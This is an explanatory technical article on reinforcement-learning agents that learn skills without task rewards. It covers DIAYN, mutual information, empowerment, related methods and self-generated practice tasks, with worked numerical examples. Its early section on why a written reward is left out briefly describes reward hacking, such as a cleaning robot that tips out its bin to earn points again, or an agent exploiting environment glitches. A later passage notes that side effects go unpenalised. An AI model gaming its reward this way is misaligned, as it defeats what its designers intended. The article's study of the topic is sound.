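# Reinforcement-learning agents that generate their own goals and rewards, and what this means for controlling them

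## Rewards, skills and mutual information

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent is in some *state* (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an *action*, such as turning a motor. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run, or *episode*. This total is usually the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

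In most applications, a person writes the rule that determines the reward, which might be based on points in a game or the distance between a gripper and a cup. Some agents train without any such rule. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a random *skill code*, z, perhaps a number from 1 to 50, which the policy takes as an extra input. A second learned model, the *discriminator*, predicts the code from the states the agent visits, and the agent receives reward when the prediction is good. A *skill* is the behaviour the policy produces while the code stays fixed. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) used a method of this kind to train simulated bodies to run, hop and flip, although the reward included no term for running or hopping. Such methods appeal to people who want machines to learn a broad repertoire by themselves, but they create difficulties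 for people who have to predict or answer for what the machines will do.

### Why leave out the written reward

A reward function stands in for what its writer wants, but an agent can sometimes earn reward without doing what the writer wants. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each item it drops in a bin could tip the bin out and start again. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the reward function is at fault, as with the cleaning robot. In other cases the reward function is reasonable, but the agent finds a glitch in the training environment that lets it skip the challenge, so the environment needs fixing.

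Engineers mostly deal with this by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving agents. The researchers described how they had designed the reward for 8 publications, and in all 8 cases they had written a first version and then adjusted it until the agent drove acceptably. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) conjectures that this process can eventually work, but is slow and depends on expertise that many people who know the task lack.

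Language models can also write faulty reward functions. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions from two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks for dexterous robot hands. About 21% of Eureka's rewards and 13% of URDP's gave the agent no useful signal to learn from. Another 10% of Eureka's and 5% of URDP's let the agent score highly while failing the task. The paper uses both systems as baselines for its own method, so it may overstate their failure rates, but neither kind of failure appears to be rare.

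Even a correct reward can be useless if the agent almost never receives it. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the standard example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player earns a reward only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room, and both take a long series of specific moves. An agent that starts by moving more or less at random gets no sign of whether it is making progress. An engineer can add smaller rewards along the way, but this tends to require the knowledge that training was supposed to supply. For example, an engineer must already know the shortest path through a maze to reward progress through it properly.

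People could also judge the behaviour themselves, but Eysenbach and colleagues point out that in many settings practice in the environment uses few resources, while each evaluation takes up a person's time. They also note that in an unfamiliar environment it may be hard to say what tasks an agent should learn, which is another reason to start without a task reward. Skills the agent has already learned can then be used for several tasks, including ones nobody had thought of during training.

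None of this gets rid of design. Somebody still writes the formula that replaces the task reward, and decides what the agent can observe.

### Rewards for novelty and rewards for competence

An *intrinsic reward* is a training signal that a program computes from the agent's own experience, without a score from a person or a task. The term comes from psychology, where the usual example is a student who does mathematics out of interest rather than for a grade. A motive can arise inside the body and still be extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues count hunger as extrinsic, for example, because people act on it to get something from the environment.

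Many intrinsic rewards are based on novelty or surprise. In a simple version, the agent learns a model that predicts the next state, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. Another version gives larger rewards for states farther from those already in memory, which favors rarely visited regions. Both methods train a single policy that seeks unfamiliar states, and the reward shrinks as those states become familiar. The best-known failure is the white-noise problem, in which a source of random noise in a simulated building can keep a surprise-seeking agent watching indefinitely because the next image is always unpredictable. Remedies include predicting only the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, or rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error.

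*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two families of rewards. Knowledge-based rewards compare what happens with what the agent knows. Competence-based rewards encourage control by rewarding the agent for achieving goals it has generated itself. The agent with the random skill code belongs to the competence family. Its reward depends on whether the code makes a recognisable difference to what happens, so training produces many distinguishable skills within one policy.

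Competence methods have so far been less effective for exploration than the alternatives. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train first without a task, found them well behind other methods and suggests that they could support too few skills. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives in a common system. It used each objective to gather experience, then measured how well the resulting model of the environment supported tasks the agent had not yet practised. Rewards for curiosity, such as those based on prediction error or uncertainty, did best overall. Many competence methods that had beaten random exploration when the agent could sense its own joints gave no benefit in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, when the agent had only images. Keller and colleagues suspect the cause is these methods' way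 of estimating mutual information, which works poorly on inputs as large as images.

These comparisons measure how useful the experience is for later tasks, but control also depends on whether a person can select the agent's behaviour. If a policy takes a skill code as input, a person can try code 17 after training, see what the robot does, and set code 17 again to get roughly the same behaviour. A policy that simply seeks novelty has no such input.

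### Entropy and mutual information

To say exactly what "a recognisable difference" amounts to takes two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a random quantity is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A quantity whose value is certain has entropy 0. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and a fair draw from 50 codes has ln 50, about 3.91. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the skill code Z and the state S it is

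I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about the code that remains, on average, after one has seen the state.

For example, an agent might have two equally likely skill codes and act in a building with a left room and a right room. An observer sees only which room the agent ends up in. Before seeing the room, the observer has ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty about the code.

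| What the policy does | Uncertainty about the code after seeing the room (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a room at random, whatever the code | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always goes left, whatever the code | 0.693 | 0 |
| Goes left on code 1 and right on code 2, nine times in ten | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Goes left on code 1 and right on code 2, every time | 0 | 0.693 |

An observer who sees the agent in the left room can be 90% sure that the code is 1, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The right room gives the same figure by symmetry.

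An agent that picks a room at random visits the whole building, and an agent that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but both score zero. Mutual information can also be written as I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z), which makes the reason easier to see. It is high only when the states vary across the codes and are predictable once the code is known.

With two equally likely codes, the measure cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693), however large the building, so an agent that already goes to the room for its code gains nothing by finding a third room. The measure also does not depend on what the states are. Its value stays the same if the rooms are swapped, so that code 1 now means right, or if they are replaced with two adjacent floor tiles that the observer can tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in states makes skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully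 diverse, and their method also rewards randomness in the actions to push the skills further apart. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) describes an agent that can still satisfy the objective by dividing a disc into slices, one for each code, and staying near its starting point at the centre. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) likewise criticises mutual information because, by itself, it does not favour meaningful behaviour over arbitrary movements that happen to be distinguishable. The paper's remedy is to have the agents play competitive games, which adds a preference from outside.

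### Empowerment, the older idea

An agent's *empowerment* in a given state is the largest mutual information it could create between its actions and what its sensors later register. Empowerment is zero if none of the agent's actions makes a difference it can perceive. On a grid where four moves lead to four different squares, it is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) trace the concept to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005.

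Skill learning keeps the mutual information but replaces single actions with skill codes. This changes the original concept, which is about what an agent *could* do. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call that potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the influence that a particular set of skills actually exerts. In their example, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak of a mountain, where every trail is open, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment walks down a different trail for each skill code. Methods that train skills by mutual information maximise effective empowerment, although some papers on these methods call both kinds simply "empowerment". So a finding that empowered agents keep their options open does not necessarily apply to an agent with learned skills.

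### Three things people call generating a goal

Researchers say that many kinds of agents "generate their own goals", but the phrase covers rather different things. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact representation of what the agent is to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. This definition helps to distinguish the cases, because one can ask where each part came from.

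An agent may generate a goal by sampling a skill code, which then represents the goal. The code has no meaning at the start of training and acquires one as the policy and the discriminator adapt to each other. Which code gets which meaning is arbitrary, since exchanging two labels, such as 4 and 17, leaves the mutual information unchanged. People choose the number of codes and which parts of the state the discriminator receives as input, but not what each code will come to represent.

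Another agent picks one of its past observations as a goal, such as a position it reached or an image it recorded, and tries to return to it. This goal has a definite meaning from the start, and a person can inspect it. Although the goal comes from the agent's own history, progress is typically measured by a distance that an engineer has chosen, and the agent succeeds when that distance falls below some threshold. Failed attempts can also be used for training. If the agent aimed for one corner of a maze and finished in another, the training program can relabel the episode as a successful trip to the place where it ended.

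The goal may also be a task in words, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer". *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) favours language because sentences can be abstract and because known goals combine into new ones, which is hard to do with stored images. (*Autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", describes agents that set their own goals.) In some systems, a language model writes the goals. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, the model writes each goal as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of the goal's difficulty and learnability, and a separate agent trains on the results. Both halves of the goal then come from a model that learned from human text. Anyone who can read the code can see what it rewards, but a machine-written reward can fail in the same ways as a human-written one.

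In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it applies are its own. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent evaluates its behaviour by the reward it collects, but somebody else wrote the standards. In their view, intrinsic rewards make an agent less dependent on other people's standards but not fully autonomous. For the agent with the skill code, people wrote the standard ("be recognisable") but left out nearly everything one would normally call the goal. The rest could come from the agent's body and surroundings, the engineer's choice of what the discriminator sees, accidents of training, or, for tasks in words, the text that a language model learned from. A person who wanted a different goal would have to intervene at whichever source fixes the goal's content, so that source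 needs to be identified in each case.

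## How a latent variable and a discriminator produce a reward

To train an agent to be recognisable, a program needs a number it can compute at every step. Eysenbach and colleagues base their method, DIAYN, on three requirements. First, the skill code should determine which states the agent visits. The code is called a latent variable because an observer sees only its effects. Second, the discriminator should identify the code from states rather than actions, because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is squeezing a cup if the cup doesn't move. Third, each skill should act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. This pushes skills apart, because an erratic skill that stays close to another will keep straying into states where the discriminator can't distinguish them.

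### From three requirements to one formula

With S for the state, A for the action and Z for the code, the objective is

F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S).

I(S; Z) is the mutual information from the two-room example. H(A | S) is how uncertain the next action is when the state is known but the code is not, so it is high when the skills, taken together, act unpredictably. I(A; Z | S) measures how much the action reveals about the code beyond what the state reveals. Subtracting it discourages policies whose code can be identified from their actions alone.

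Both mutual informations expand into entropies:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z).

After substitution into the objective, H(A | S) appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two copies cancel, which leaves

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

H(Z) is largest when all codes are equally likely, which a designer can ensure by drawing them uniformly. Maximising −H(Z | S) makes the code easier to infer from the state. H(A | S, Z) is high when the action is hard to predict even from both the state and the code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this last term as protection against a policy that collapses too early.

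More random actions make skills harder to tell apart, so DIAYN multiplies the action entropy by a weight, α, which Eysenbach and colleagues set to 0.1. When they tested other values on a point moving around a box, a small α produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A larger α spread the skills over more of the box, but raising it further made them hard to distinguish.

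### Replacing the unknown posterior

The entropy H(Z | S) is the average of −ln p(z | s), where p(z | s) is the *posterior*, the true probability of code z given that the agent is in state s. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(z | s) = p(s | z) p(z) / Σ p(s | z′) p(z′),

with the sum running over all codes z′. Here p(s | z) is how often the policy visits state s under code z. In a building with two rooms one could count visits. The simulated four-legged "ant" in the DIAYN experiments has a state of 111 numbers, so almost no state ever recurs exactly. The visiting frequencies also depend on physics that the agent does not know, and they shift whenever the policy changes.

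DIAYN gets round this with the discriminator, a neural network q(z | s) that estimates the posterior. The substitution is safe in one direction, because

E[ln p(z | s)] = E[ln q(z | s)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)],

where E is an average over codes and the states visited under them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they agree. Dropping it can only lower the total, so

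I(S; Z) ≥ E[ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)].

The right-hand side is the *variational lower bound*, a computable quantity that never exceeds the mutual information. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) derived it this way for an earlier skill-learning method closely related to DIAYN.

For the policy that goes to the room for its code nine times in ten, the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. The bound reaches this value only when the discriminator's probabilities are right. If the discriminator assigns 70% to the likelier code when the correct probability is 90%, the bound is 0.252. If it is overconfident and assigns 99%, the bound is 0.224. On average, then, a bad discriminator makes skills look less distinct than they are.

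### The reward, with four codes

The quantity inside the average becomes the reward for each state the agent visits:

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z).

Suppose the agent is a robot in a walled yard that draws one of four equally likely codes, so that p(z) = 0.25. For a spot by the north wall, the discriminator gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05 to codes 1 to 4. The reward for standing there depends on which code the agent drew.

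| Probability given to the code in use | Reward (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 0.20 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 1.00 | 1.39, which is ln 4 |

The agent's reward at this spot is 1.03 under code 2 and −1.61 under code 1, so the wall itself has no value to the agent. The reward is at most ln 4, about 1.39, but has no lower bound. If the discriminator assigns the active code a probability of 0.001, the reward is −5.52. The penalty for a confident misidentification can therefore be larger than the reward for perfect recognition.

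If the four probabilities are accurate, the average reward at this spot is about 0.52. In *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) exponentiate the average reward to get an effective number of skills. This number is 1 when the discriminator does no better than chance, 4 when it recognizes every skill perfectly, and about 1.7 for an average reward of 0.52. It is easier to read than a value in nats, but it counts only skills the discriminator can tell apart.

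With a uniform prior, −ln p(z) is the same for every code and state, but it still affects behaviour when an episode can end early. Since ln q(z | s) is never positive, an agent rewarded with that alone would do best to end the episode as soon as possible, for example by falling over. Adding ln 4 makes the reward for each further step positive as long as the discriminator beats chance. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term partly to encourage the agent to stay alive, but note that it can be removed in tasks such as mountain car, where a car has to climb a hill and should finish quickly.

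### The training loop

DIAYN repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a code z from the uniform prior and keeps it until the episode ends.
2. The policy receives the current state together with the code, and produces a probability distribution from which the program samples an action.
3. The environment moves to a new state. The discriminator assigns a probability to each code, and the program computes the reward from the probability of the true one.
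4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, updates the policy.
5. The discriminator trains on the same states. The program knows which code it drew, so every visited state is a labelled example, and no person has to label anything.

Soft actor-critic trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. It shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates and adds a bonus for keeping the actions random. That bonus supplies the H(A | S, Z) term, so the reward does not include it.

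The critic estimates the total reward over many steps, so skills do not have to be distinguishable everywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues placed an agent in a hallway that opens into a large room. All codes look alike in the hallway and earn almost no reward there, but the agent learned to walk through it and go to different parts of the room depending on the code.

The policy and the discriminator are both trained to raise the average of ln q(z | s), so they play a cooperative game. Strouse and colleagues compare it to communication, in which the policy encodes z in a trajectory and the discriminator decodes it. In an adversarial game, each side gains at the other's expense, and training can cycle instead of converging. Eysenbach and colleagues credit cooperation with avoiding many of those instabilities, and they found that changing the random seed had little visible effect on the kinds of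 skills learned. They have no proof that training converges when the policy and discriminator are neural networks, but ordinary deep reinforcement learning has no such proof either.

Training the policy and the discriminator toward the same goal may also explain how arbitrary codes come to stand for particular behaviours. The untrained policy presumably behaves slightly differently under each code by chance, and once the discriminator detects a difference, the policy is rewarded for enlarging it.

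### Why the reward keeps changing

In an ordinary task, reaching the cup earns the same reward throughout training. Here the reward depends on the discriminator, which is also learning, so the reward for reaching the same place can change. Suppose all four codes begin to send the robot to the north wall equally often, while the discriminator still gives code 2 a probability of 0.70 there. The average reward at the wall is −0.60. After retraining, the discriminator gives each code 0.25 and the average rises to 0. If instead only code 2 sends the robot to the wall, its reward there climbs from 1.03 towards 1.39 as the discriminator retrains. A rising reward curve therefore shows that the policy and the discriminator agree better, and cannot be read as progress on a fixed task.

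The changing reward made training difficult from the beginning. Gregor and colleagues describe theirs as "noisy and changing as the agent learns". Their method worked in small grids with simple linear models but failed when they used neural networks instead. They got it to work by fixing the reward for a while as the policy trained, then fixing the policy as the reward model trained. Even then, only some runs with continuous codes succeeded.

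Algorithms such as soft actor-critic store old experience and reuse it, but a stored reward goes out of date when the model that produced it changes. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) recompute each stored transition's reward with the latest model every time they use it. The model's training data also go out of date, because they come partly from older versions of the policy, so Sharma and colleagues reweight them towards what the current policy would do. In their tests, storing 10,000 transitions with this correction consistently worked better than storing 1,000,000.

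The discriminator has no training data from states the agent has never visited, so it tends to give the true code a low probability there, and the agent loses reward for exploring. Gregor and colleagues noticed this problem in 2016, when their agent organised familiar territory well but seemed to fail to explore beyond it. Strouse and colleagues call it pessimistic exploration. They point out that a discriminator can be uncertain because several skills visit the same state, which the policy should correct, or because it has too little data, which more visits would fix.

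To separate the two cases, the method trains several discriminators and adds a bonus equal to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. If one discriminator is certain of code 1 and another is certain of code 2, the average prediction is an even split and the bonus is ln 2. If both predict an even split, the bonus is zero. The discriminators come to agree on familiar states, so the bonus fades there. The agent learned more skills with the bonus, both in a small grid of four rooms and across a suite of 57 Atari games. However, the bonus adds a reward for novelty to an objective that was meant to reward control.

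### Other choices of what to recognise

DIAYN scores every state separately. Other methods keep the skill code but change what the learned model has to predict.

| Method | What the model predicts | When the reward arrives | How the method draws codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Intrinsic Control | The code, from the final state | End of the run | Learned or fixed distribution |
| DIAYN | The code, from each state | Every step | Fixed and uniform |
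| VALOR | The code, from the whole trajectory | End of the run | Uniform, optionally over a growing number of codes |
| DADS | The next state, from the current state and the code | Every step | Fixed and uniform, often continuous |

Variational Intrinsic Control rewards an agent for where it ends up, regardless of the route. In one test, Gregor and colleagues used 30 codes on a grid where, after each step, a random push moved the agent with probability 0.2. Despite the pushes, the agent learned to steer to different small areas under different codes. The paper also tries a version with no separate codes, in which one network infers the agent's action choices from its final observation. On a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, this version reached 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 distinguishable end points.

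Walking in a circle and standing still can end in the same final state, so a discriminator that receives only that state cannot tell them apart. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) presents VALOR, a method designed to reward patterns of movement. Its discriminator receives only the changes between 11 evenly spaced snapshots of an episode. Standing still in any pose produces inputs of zero, so the agent cannot earn reward by holding a different pose for each skill. Using few snapshots also hides fast jitter, which could otherwise carry the latent code. The discriminator never receives the actions, because the policy could then signal the code directly through them and ignore the environment.

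Achiam and colleagues compared VALOR with DIAYN and a fixed-prior form of Variational Intrinsic Control, using 64 codes on simulated walking and swimming bodies. All three methods found similar ranges of movement. DIAYN learned faster, probably because it receives a reward at every step, but it more often learned skills that reach a fixed pose or position and stay there. The researchers warn that evaluation is partly subjective and that their results may not be definitive. On a more complex simulated toddler, VALOR had learned only 40 behaviours after 15,000 training iterations, and these looked extremely unnatural. The researchers' explanation is that the objective rewards any behaviours that can be told apart, and natural movements are a tiny fraction of those such a complex body can make.

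Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, turn the prediction around. Their method, DADS, maximises the information that the code gives about the next state s′ when the current state s is already known:

I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z).

The agent should produce varied transitions overall, but predictable ones once the code is known. A learned model q(s′ | s, z) predicts the next state under each code, and the reward compares the prediction for the code in use with the average over L codes drawn from the prior:

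r = ln q(s′ | s, z) − ln [(1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)].

With four codes, for example, the model might give an observed transition a probability density of 0.8 under the code in use, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 under the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.25), or 1.16. As in DIAYN, the maximum reward is ln 4. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the average only approximates the true p(s′ | s), and that using it means the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information. The computed objective can therefore be too high.

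The model that DADS learns can predict what a code will do before the robot acts, which a DIAYN discriminator cannot. A planner can use the model to simulate several sequences of codes and choose one that suits a task. Rewarding predictability also changes which skills the agent learns. For example, DADS discourages the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from doing flips because the landing is hard to predict, even though no one wrote a rule against them.

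### Learned and fixed priors

The *prior* is the distribution from which the program draws codes. Learning it, as Gregor and colleagues did, can increase the mutual information. Suppose code 1 leads to one place while codes 2 and 3 both lead to another. If the program draws codes uniformly, the agent reaches the second place two times in three, and the mutual information is 0.637 nats. Drawing code 1 half the time raises this to 0.693, the maximum for two places. Their full algorithm learns the prior by making codes that earn a high reward more likely in later draws.

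Eysenbach and colleagues trained their own method with 50 codes and compared a fixed prior with one that adapted during training. The adaptive prior made each code's probability proportional to the exponential of its average ln q(z | s), so a code that the discriminator consistently recognises with probability 0.7 comes up seven times as often as one recognised with probability 0.1. On the half-cheetah, the adaptive prior soon drew only a handful of codes. The effective number of skills, measured as the exponential of H(Z), fell about tenfold, while the fixed prior kept all 50 in use. The same thing happened on two simpler control tasks.

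With a learned prior, codes that are already distinctive get more practice and improve, while the rest hardly train at all. "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN) calls this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that accumulate. The comparison labels the learned-prior version Variational Intrinsic Control, but it is a reimplementation inside DIAYN. Gregor and colleagues, who invented the original method, had kept the prior uniform in their grid experiment with 30 codes. The comparison is therefore evidence against learning a prior in this way, and weaker evidence against the original method as they ran it.

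Ji and colleagues also prove that a fixed prior that draws uniformly from finitely many codes can give less than the maximum achievable mutual information. In their example, one code always leads to the same state, and the other leads there only half the time. The best prior draws the less reliable code 40% of the time and gives 0.223 nats, while a uniform prior gives 0.216, about 3% less. Ji and colleagues prove that a continuous uniform prior avoids this loss, because the policy can assign a larger part of the range to one behaviour than to another.

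The proof is about what the best possible policy could achieve, and continuous codes have had mixed results in practice. Gregor and colleagues struggled with them, while Sharma and colleagues found that they gave the ant more varied paths than 20 discrete codes did. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) uses codes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, each a set of proportions, as a compromise between expressiveness and ease of recognition.

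Other methods change which codes get practice without simply favouring the strongest. Achiam and colleagues begin with few codes and add more when the discriminator gives the true one a probability of roughly 0.86. The number grows by about half each time, such as from 8 to 13 and then to 20. This stabilised training and let a simple point agent learn hundreds of behaviours, although they caution that the extra codes may only divide existing behaviours more finely. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) gives priority to codes whose practice most improves the discriminator across all skills, so a code that is already easy to recognise has no automatic advantage.

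### What the designer still fixes

The designer of such an agent chooses the objective and often adds other terms to the reward formula. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) combines a DIAYN-type reward with hand-weighted penalties for vertical speed, pitching and rolling, and motor torque. Achiam and colleagues gave their ant a small penalty for falling over. In this literature, "without a reward function" usually means without a *task* reward, so a robot's smooth movement may come from the penalties rather than the skill objective.

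The designer also chooses the prior, including the number of codes and whether they are discrete. The number of codes caps the mutual information, which limits how many skills the agent is rewarded for separating.

The observations given to the discriminator have the most direct effect on how the skills differ. Eysenbach and colleagues replace q(z | s) with q(z | f(s)), where f is any function of the state the designer chooses. For an ant that had to visit a series of waypoints, they used its centre of mass. The skills then differed in where the ant went and were more useful for the task. If the discriminator receives only a position, the ant gets no reward for waving a leg in a distinctive way. The discriminator's reward also does not depend on anything else left out of f, so an agent that knocks over a vase on its way to a recognisable position gets the same reward as one that walks around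 it.

Finally, the designer supplies the environment: the body, the starting position and the conditions under which an episode ends. These details can affect which skills the agent learns even when the reward formula stays the same. Sharma and colleagues used episodes of 200 steps for the stable ant but 1,000 for the humanoid, which falls easily, because longer episodes helped filter out unstable skills.

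## How agents build their own training tasks

When DIAYN finishes training, its discriminator stops changing but still assigns each state a probability for every code. Each code therefore defines a fixed reward function that another agent can train on, so a run with 20 codes produces 20 practice tasks without a person writing any of them. Other methods specify self-made tasks with an image or a description of the scene instead of a code. The choice of format affects how much a person can find out about a task before the agent practises it.

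### Turning a discriminator into a set of tasks

*Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Finn and colleagues, 2018) uses tasks that the agent builds itself for *meta-learning*, in which an agent practises many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. A person normally designs the practice tasks, and the agent does best on new tasks that resemble the ones it practised.

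Their method runs DIAYN, discards the policy and keeps the discriminator D. The reward for task z is

r_z(s) = ln D(z | s).

In the walled yard from the earlier example, the discriminator gave code 2 a probability of 0.70 at the north wall and code 1 a probability of 0.05. The agent therefore earns a reward of ln 0.70 = −0.36 for standing there in task 2 and ln 0.05 = −3.00 in task 1. The formula leaves out the constant −ln p(z).

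A second algorithm, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), then searches for good starting parameters, θ, for a new policy. For each task it takes a learning step

θ′ = θ + η∇J_z(θ),

where J_z is the expected total reward in task z and η is the step size. MAML adjusts θ to make J_z(θ′) as high as possible on average across the tasks. The policy does not have to be good at any task to begin with, as long as it becomes good after a little practice. When a person later supplies a reward, the policy learns it through the same kind of step.

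The new policy has no skill code as input, so a person can't select behaviour 17 and has to write a reward instead. But all of its parameters can change, and it can learn behaviours beyond the 20 that DIAYN found.

### The case for practising everything equally

Gupta and colleagues use an argument about *regret* to work out which tasks an agent should practise when nobody knows what task will come next. Regret is the amount by which a learner falls short of the best learner for the tasks it actually meets.

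Suppose every task is to end an episode in a particular goal state, and the learner has to find out by trial which state earns the reward. Let ρ(g) be the probability that it ends an episode in state g. If it does not remember its failures, it needs 1/ρ(g) episodes on average to reach g for the first time. For goals drawn from a distribution p, the regret is

Regret = Σ p(g) / ρ(g).

With four possible goals, a learner that tries them equally often needs four episodes on average, whichever goal it faces. A learner that tries them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 needs an average of 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 episodes, respectively. An adversary who knew these probabilities would always set the last goal. Any uneven distribution gives some goal a probability below one quarter, so its worst case is more than four episodes. Gupta and colleagues prove that trying goals equally often gives the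 best worst case for any finite number of states.

They then connect the result to the mutual information between codes and final states. This mutual information is largest when the final states are spread evenly and each code leads to exactly one of them. A set of tasks that maximises it therefore covers the goals uniformly, which is also the best preparation against the adversary.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a restricted class of tasks. Eysenbach and Gupta (2020) add in *Unsupervised meta-learning* that it covers only learners without memory. A learner that remembered which of the four goals it had already tried could try them in any order and need at most four episodes, so the probabilities would matter much less. Eysenbach and Gupta expect learners with memory to perform better, and say that a different way of proposing tasks may suit these learners best.

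The practical method also falls short of the theorem's ideal. Reaching the maximum requires at least as many codes as states, but the experiments used 20 or 50 codes in continuous environments. DIAYN also rewards the agent for being recognisable throughout an episode, not just at the end.

People usually know something about the coming task, whereas a worst-case standard makes sense for someone who knows nothing about it. In *DISCOVER*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent facing a complex task should practise simpler tasks relevant to it.

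### What arbitrary practice teaches

Gupta and colleagues tested their method on a point moving in a plane, the half-cheetah and the ant. DIAYN supplied 50 practice tasks for the point and 20 for each of the others. The point and the ant then had to reach chosen positions, while the half-cheetah had to run at chosen speeds. They averaged the results over 20 such test tasks.

In all three environments, the practised policy learned the test tasks substantially faster than one that started from scratch. It also matched or exceeded a policy that had practised on tasks designed by hand. On the half-cheetah, practice on hand-designed tasks gave a faster start but a worse final result, and practice on a slightly wrong set of hand-designed tasks did worse than practice on DIAYN's set. These comparisons cover only the learning after a person supplies a reward, so they leave out the training that the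 practice itself required.

The most informative comparison used a discriminator whose network kept its random initial weights, so each code rewarded an arbitrary region of the state space. Practising these tasks still sped up learning for the point and the ant, although DIAYN's tasks generally worked better, especially in the harder environments. Gupta and colleagues conclude that DIAYN's success can't come only from finding the right tasks. An agent that practises almost any consistent set of tasks also learns how its actions change the world, which helps it learn new tasks.

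DIAYN's own tasks support the same reading, since many of them rewarded behaviours such as jumping and falling, which were not needed for the tests. Self-made tasks can therefore be useful without resembling anything a person wants. But a good test result gives little information about what else the agent practised.

### Tasks that change with experience

Gupta and colleagues fix the set of tasks before meta-learning begins, so it can't grow as the agent improves. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) updates the set during training. Its method, CARML, keeps a sample of 1,000 past trajectories and sorts them into 16 clusters. Each cluster becomes a task. The agent practises these tasks, and its new trajectories go into the next round of sorting. The main experiments repeated this cycle five times.

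The reward for cluster z is

r_z(s) = λ ln q(s | z) − ln q(s),

where q(s | z) is how typical state s is of the cluster and q(s) is how common it is overall. With λ = 1, Bayes' rule turns this into ln q(z | s) − ln p(z), the same reward as in DIAYN. Jabri and colleagues set λ to 0.99, which adds a slight preference for states that are unusual for the cluster. With λ = 0 the reward depends only on novelty.

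The agent learns from camera images. It gets four attempts at each task, and its memory lets it use what happened in one attempt to do better in the next. In a test in a simulated room with five objects, the agent had to reach a particular object. It had 200 time steps with the new reward and no further training of its network. It succeeded up to 71% of the time when the room stayed the same, and 59% when the objects and their positions varied. Agents without this practice needed more than a hundred times as much experience to do as well on a single object. Results were worse when the task was to move an object with a simulated robot arm, perhaps because many of the clusters captured arm movements that did not involve the object.

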